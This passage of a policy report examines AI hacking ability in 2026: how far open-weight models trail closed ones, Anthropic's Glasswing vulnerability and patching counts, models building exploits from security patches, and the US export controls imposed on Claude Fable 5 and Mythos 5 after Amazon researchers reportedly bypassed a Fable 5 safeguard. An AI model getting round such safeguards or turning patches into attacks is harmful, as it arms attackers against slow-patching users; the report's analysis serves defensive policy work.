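OpenAI spent the time on research. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, so the last stage held back very little. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which it didn't consider accurate enough to use alone. In November it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That is equally consistent with a delay that worked and a model that was never very dangerous. Readers also had no equivalent of a software patch, and they were probably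 about as easy to fool in November as in February.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

To measure the lag today, researchers test an open-weight model, find the older closed model that scored about the same, and count the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measured general ability, using an index that combines many benchmarks, so the gap in hacking ability may be different.

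*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures hacking separately. It covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single flaw, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that task, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the open-weight lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

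It reports less confidence in the network result because it has fewer tests of that kind and its simulated networks have no active defenders. It also didn't try especially hard to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The open models were also cheaper. One attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

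On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, the head start would be about 8 to 14 months. This is longer than the measured lags partly because the forecast is about when many companies will catch up, whereas a single published model is enough to end a head start.

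The lag for Mythos may also differ from the lag measured on earlier models. AISI saw unusually large jumps in cyber ability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, and cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

### Has an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview?

By December 2026, eight months after Mythos Preview was announced, an open-weight model had apparently caught up with it at finding flaws but probably not at exploiting them.

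The main candidate is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. By Z.ai's own figures, reported by eWeek, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 was behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks.

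Independent evidence also puts open models behind closed ones. An October summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* says that GLM-5.3 matched the level closed models had reached on a cyber index six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is early 2026, before Mythos Preview. In *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, the security company Hacktron describes a test with an exploit for PHP, the language behind a large share of the world's websites. Leading closed models adapted the exploit to a new target in hours, but the open models Hacktron tried didn't manage it. British and American government testers found that another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder.

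Lambert (2026) takes the opposite view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* A few weeks earlier, he had written that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level by all measures, that little had changed in the month after its release, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. By the end of October he largely stood by this but was nervous about it, because a run of critical vulnerabilities and attacks had led people in the industry to speak of "Black October".

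His claim about GLM-5.3 seems too strong given the results on exploitation, and a month is a short time to look for harm. But October's events don't prove him wrong. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that the two groups that discovered the worst PHP flaws used OpenAI's models and in-house models at Wiz, a Google company. Investigators who traced one campaign against firewalls found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's server, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

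### What the first defenders did with the time

Glasswing's first partners, about 50 organisations, found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software within about a month. Anthropic says Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. There is no public total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed.

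The figures are better for open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, and Coopersmith (2026) recorded an early version of it in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
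| Patch installed by most users | Unknown | Unknown |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 of them. But only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after this review, so thousands of confirmed flaws apparently had not yet been reported. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

Anthropic says verifying, reporting and patching are the bottleneck. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down. Businesses that fix their own code have an easier time. In Claude Security's first three weeks, customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

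Anthropic's numbers have drawn criticism. After the May update, Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's totals with its public ledger of individual findings around the start of September. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check his comparison. The difference in ratings is a reason to suspect that some of the 10,000 flaws labeled "serious" are less serious than that.

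### How many flaws close before the head start ends?

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the speed of patching. Suppose defenders report a batch of flaws on the first day, and each unpatched flaw has the same chance of getting a patch on any given day. If *L* is the length of the head start, *d* the time users take to install a patch and *m* the average time from report to patch, the share of flaws closed in time is

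1 − e^(−(*L* − *d*)/*m*)

A head start of six months is within the measured range. The installation time of one month is a guess, since nobody has published a figure for these patches. The table uses three values for the average patch time.

| Average time to patch | Closed in time, six-month head start | Closed in time, three-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Over 99% | 99% |
| Three months | 81% | 49% |
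| 30 months | 15% | 6% |

Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But at the time, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The average presumably covers only those 75, so it leaves out the slow cases. The usual deadline in coordinated disclosure is three months.

The 30-month figure comes from the dashboard. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of patched flaws rose by 532, while an average of about 3,000 reported flaws were open. At that rate, an open flaw has about a 1 in 900 chance of being patched each day. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for the flaws that matter most, because maintainers deal with serious flaws first, some reports are false alarms, and Anthropic misses some patches released without a public notice. But it also excludes nearly 33,000 possible flaws that Anthropic had found but not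 yet reported.

Halving the head start makes almost no difference if patching is very fast, but if patching is slow, it cuts the share of flaws closed in time by more than half, because the month for installation takes up a larger share of the shorter head start. Faster patching can more than make up for a shorter head start. With an average patch time of three months, defenders close 49% of the flaws in a three-month head start, compared with 15% in six months at the dashboard's rate. If installation takes a month, Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 was too short for most users to install a patch.

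The model treats the end of the head start as a single day. In reality, attackers catch up gradually, so some late patches are still useful.

### Differential access

In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose making better use of the head start. They wrote the paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Differential access means controlling who can use a cyber-capable model so as to favour defenders over attackers. Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber are examples, but Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt think the companies behind them concentrate too much on access and too little on what defenders do with it.

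A hospital with a Mythos account still needs people who can connect the model to its systems, judge the results and make repairs. Cost is another obstacle, since Mythos is roughly 25 times as expensive to run as smaller models. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to negotiate access to both powerful and cheaper models for its agencies and for operators of critical infrastructure. They also want the government to look for flaws in software it maintains itself, because no outside company is responsible for fixing them. They call for standards and shared tools that automate defensive work, so that organisations don't each have to build their own.

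### When a patch gives the flaw away

Patching more flaws can also help attackers, who can compare the code before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed. This used to require scarce specialists. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview started from 18 recent Firefox security patches and built eight working exploits by itself. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

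Open-weight models can do some of this too. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. As Lambert points out, an attacker would still need to get people to visit a prepared website. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. Keeping the reports private helps less if a model can reconstruct the flaw from the corrected code.

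Recent attacks show how little time users may have. Attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, one day after its disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). Amazon saw an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix came out, and the fix left out older versions of PHP. Attackers were still using the flaws in Plex, a media server that many people run at home, to install cryptocurrency-mining software in October, although the patch had been available since early August.

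A programme that produces patches faster than people install them can leave slow users worse off for a while. But keeping quiet about a flaw doesn't make users safe, because someone else may find it. Garrity counted 18 findings in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. It is better to get patches installed sooner, for example through automatic updates.

### Organisations that can't keep up

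Some organisations, such as hospitals and utilities, can't install patches quickly even when they want to. Their systems need to run all day, and every patch has to be tested and its disruption planned for. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

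Such organisations don't have to use Mythos to benefit from it. If Microsoft or the maker of a hospital's database uses it to find a flaw before attackers do, the hospital gets the repair without having to understand how the flaw was found. But the hospital still has to install it, and small organisations often lack the staff to do this promptly.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt suggest that operators first patch the flaws attackers are most likely to use, and protect systems in other ways where patching isn't practical. For example, a hospital might disconnect an old scanner from the internet. Anthropic also recommends safer default settings, multi-factor login and detailed logs. These measures don't depend on a particular patch arriving in time, so they remain useful after the head start ends.

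## Who decides who is trusted, and who bears the cost?

A head start mainly helps the defenders who have access, so it matters who chooses them. Until June 2026, AI companies made that choice almost alone. That month the US government offered to help companies choose, then barred every foreign national from using Anthropic's two newest models. Two weeks later, it let approved American organisations use one of the models again.

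### The order on government previews

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. Under it, the director of the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies had 60 days to design the procedure. Developers don't have to take part, and Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

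The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the executive order could hurt American competitiveness, and the final version cut the review window from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. It sets up a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from the industry, to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. Since patching is the main bottleneck, the clearinghouse could matter more to small organisations than the previews.

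### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers soon bypassed one of Fable's safeguards. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary about the research. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it had little reason to invent a problem.

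At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality that evening, so it cut off access for everyone.

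| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | US organisations on a government list |
| 1 July | The public | The listed organisations, while Anthropic negotiated for its other partners |

Organisations that already had the older Mythos Preview did better, since some, including Cisco and Dragos, kept it. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, attributes the difference to the export rule rather than to merit. But the rule doesn't obviously explain why ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost the access it was expecting, because Lutnick's letter named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, not the Preview. Anthropic may have hesitated to admit a new foreign member during a dispute with the government.

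More than 100 security researchers complained publicly that the shutdown was hampering defensive work. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. Five days later, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

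On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) put their number at more than 100. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. The controls on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

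Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, told the government who the partners were, and called the arrangement a short-term step.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of these two. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days offline, having been available for three days before that.

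Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Less than a month earlier, Trump's order had disclaimed any power to require approval. The previews are still formally voluntary, but developers now know what the government can do to a company that displeases it. CyberScoop quotes Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, on "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

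### Did the bypass matter?

The government's account comes mostly from unnamed officials quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order, and they felt the company didn't take their concerns seriously. One said that on the day of the directive, Anthropic claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached.

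A source close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this to Fox Business. The source said that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. According to the source, officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

Anthropic said publicly that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The flaws were minor and already known. Weaker models could also identify them, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which foreigners could use regardless of what Lutnick decided.

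The published evidence supports Anthropic's account of what the bypass unlocked, although Anthropic published most of it. The Commerce Department's own testing centre reportedly judged even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with a bypass that unlocked everything. But according to Baran, NSA reviewers had also raised concerns. They may have seen something they couldn't publish. The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic was slow to respond, and their own accounts are the only evidence.

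Even if the officials were right about the bypass, nationality was a strange basis for restricting access. Under the directive as written, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a Canadian hospital's security team could not have. Americans lost access to the bypass only because Anthropic decided to shut out everyone.

### When is using a model an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which civilian goods and technologies need a licence to leave the United States, usually by publishing lists. But it can also tell a single company confidentially, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. Lutnick sent Anthropic such a letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier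 model.

He cited two powers. One lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that a model's reported hacking abilities are reason to worry about such services, but finds no precedent for applying the second power to every foreign person in every country.

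The directive applied inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled source code to a Brazilian engineer, the law can treat this as an export to Brazil. The rule requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable 5 probably isn't one:

- The user sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the weights or the source code.
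- In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.
- BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which the industry has relied.

The Commerce Department could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer, since a foreign laboratory can collect enough of a model's answers to imitate it. The essay counters that, for ordinary software, the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

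That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic has reported distillation campaigns that collected millions of answers. Those campaigns would justify a rule against bulk collection, but not one that stops a single Canadian from asking for help with a spreadsheet. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another basis for restricting access, that a single answer counts as technology if someone needs it to make a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter named the models without naming any such item.

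Members of Congress had already proposed a Remote Access Security Act to let BIS regulate remote use of controlled technology, which suggests they thought BIS lacked that power. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the directive as an unprecedented stretch of export law to cover mere use. Lutnick withdrew the directive, but that didn't settle whether he had the authority to issue it.

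Customers also had to work out what the directive meant for them. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for every internal tool, automated agent or sales platform that might call Fable 5 in the background, and to find out which foreign employees could access it. A software company with 12 employees in three countries probably lacks the compliance department that a large bank has for this work.

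### The rule on weights, and why it spared published ones

Sending a file of weights abroad is much easier to call an export, because the recipient gets the technology itself. In January 2025 BIS created a list entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted chips.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the entry didn't cover open-weight models, or closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones. The second exception followed from the first, since there is little point in restricting a closed model when anyone can download a better one. Each open-weight release that beat the previous best would therefore have raised the threshold for controlling closed models.

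The government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule but did not remove or enforce it then, though some accounts date its end to the announcement. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* found the rule still on the books in January 2026. A new rule removed it, along with ECCN 4E091, on 19 November, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

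By December 2026, the list entry written for model weights was gone, but BIS could still send another developer a letter like Anthropic's. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary list entry stating which technical features cause concern, so that developers would know in advance whether it covers their models.

The November rule itself covers chips. BIS (2026) says it aims to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. For example, a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for advanced American chips if it provides more than a certain amount of remote computing to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say its rules did not cover providing computing capacity. So the government has extended its claims over remote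 access twice in six months, first to a model and then to chips. The claim over chips has a firmer basis, since each chip is a physical export and BIS can attach conditions to it.

Published weights largely escape these rules. Export law exempts software that its makers have already distributed widely. The Harvard essay connects this exception with the constitutional protection of free access to information, and suggests that Anthropic might have invoked it for Fable 5. The exception fits published weights much better, because Anthropic distributed only the model's answers, not the software. Officials would also face the practical problem they had with encryption programs in the 1990s, when requiring a licence couldn't recall the copies people abroad already had.

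The government can shut down in an afternoon a developer that keeps its weights private, watches for abuse and can cut off users. If the developer publishes its weights instead, it gives up all those controls, and the government has nothing left to switch off. If export letters became common, they would therefore give companies a reason to publish their weights.

### Companies as gatekeepers

Critics were complaining about the companies before the government stepped in. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Security companies wanted to use it in their products as well as to protect themselves. A company with access may find flaws its competitors can't, so granting access is a commercial favour, and the companies that grant it also sell security tools.

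Axios points out that selective access lets developers keep dangerous abilities away from the public and still charge for them, at a time when the developers are considering selling shares. The safety reasons may still be sincere, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a developer refused access for safety or business reasons.

The early choices were also hard to examine. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* noted in April that there was no full list of Glasswing's members. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had not received access, although the NSA was reportedly using the model. The administration and Anthropic were fighting in court at the time, but there is no public evidence that this was why CISA lacked access, and the White House was reportedly arranging access for other agencies. Still, CISA, which warns water companies about attacks, needed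 Mythos more than the NSA, which has its own hackers.

The companies' best reply is that someone had to decide quickly whom to trust. Anthropic considered its model too dangerous to release, and no public body was ready to do the vetting. It has since replaced invitations with published criteria and allowed rejected applicants to reapply after a week. It also says it wants legal rules. In its statement on the June directive, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI called the government reviews of its model unsustainable.

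*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse rejected applicants have. Anthropic's October programme partly answers the question about criteria, but applicants who think they were wrongly rejected reapply to Anthropic itself.

### Whom do the criteria exclude?

| Criterion | Who has used it | Who loses out |
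|---|---|---|
| How much harm an attack on the organisation could do | Anthropic, for Glasswing | Small firms and most volunteer maintainers |
| Identity documents and a paid plan | OpenAI and Anthropic, for individuals in their lower tiers | People without an accepted document, and people where the company doesn't sell |
| Proof of an established team or organisation | OpenAI and Anthropic, for their upper tiers | Independent researchers and new firms, however skilled |
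| Nationality | The US government, on 12 June | All foreign nationals, including allied agencies and Anthropic's own staff |
| A government list | The US government, on 26 June | Foreign organisations, and American ones that officials hadn't approved |

Nationality is the worst of these tests of trustworthiness. It is a poor predictor of what a person will do with a model, and the man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters was an American army scientist. Choosing organisations by how much harm an attack on them could do makes sense while access is scarce, but becomes hard to defend once a developer can serve thousands.

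Requiring an established team filters out impostors, but it also makes access more expensive for small firms, because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that background checks, managed devices and network controls cost a firm $30,000 to set up. That is $400 per tester for a firm with 75 testers, but $10,000 per tester for a firm with three. The smaller firm might reasonably download an open-weight model instead.

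People without accepted documents have fewer ways to get access. A refugee who finds software flaws for a living may have no valid passport, and research skill doesn't solve that problem. NTI's framework for biological tools lets reviewers speak to a colleague who knows the applicant's plans. AI companies could let a software maintainer vouch for an applicant's earlier reports, though impostors would try to exploit that too.

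Most of the available numbers don't measure how often these rules turn away people who should get in. Anthropic publishes target review times and admits that it is not meeting its target for Red Team applications, while OpenAI states no target for Daybreak. Membership totals, such as the 200 organisations with Mythos Preview, count only those who got in. To judge fairness, outsiders would need the number of applications, refusals and successful reapplications, along with waiting times, all broken down by applicant size and country. The Federal Select Agent Program reports each year how many people it approves and how many it bars, so publishing at least the totals is compatible with security.

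### Should a government or an independent body do the vetting?

Governments can check things that companies can't, such as criminal records and intelligence about front companies. In principle, they also answer to courts and voters. Anthropic already reviews applicants for its most sensitive tier together with the US government. A power company would probably rather prove its credentials once to an agency than separately to each developer.

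The June episode gives little reason for confidence in this. Officials drew up a list of approved organisations using unpublished criteria and could change it whenever they liked. The executive order relies on a classified threshold, so a developer can't work out beforehand whether its model will qualify. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, a published law that lets officials demand access to a model to evaluate it. The comparison is fair on openness, but those powers cover testing models rather than choosing who can use them.

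RUSI also worries about capture, meaning that governments could shape what companies offer. Being a trusted partner of the US government can bring contracts, which gives companies a reason to agree to access they would otherwise resist. Each company negotiates alone, and Anthropic had even less room to refuse because the administration had designated it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. RUSI therefore wants industry-wide standards that a company could cite when officials ask for more.

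An independent body would probably be most useful for appeals and audits. Companies know their own models and can keep checking identities, as DNA suppliers do. The independent body could publish common criteria, set deadlines, inspect a sample of refusals and overrule a company that had treated a competitor unfairly. Bloomfield and colleagues want deadlines and independent appeals for the data controls they propose, for much the same reason. The difficulty is liability, because a company will not want to take the blame if the body orders it to admit someone who then attacks a hospital.

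### Allied countries

Foreign governments have no say in choosing the officials who draw up an American list, and the cut-off in June showed how little notice they might get before losing access. RUSI expects it to strengthen existing efforts to build AI at home. The European Commission has proposed measures to expand Europe's AI infrastructure, and a group of British defence and industrial companies has announced a "fully sovereign" model. RUSI doubts that such projects will bring full independence, because training a competitive model is very expensive.

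Open-weight models are the cheaper alternative. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. A government that runs such a model on its own computers gets a tool that no foreign official can withdraw, but the model has weaker safeguards and lags by perhaps four to seven months in hacking ability. That may well be a good trade-off for routine scanning and patching, but it is a worse one for a country facing attackers who have something like Mythos.

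Some American companies have tried to reassure foreign customers with contracts. Microsoft has promised Europeans that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services there. A lawsuit might eventually restore access, but Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.
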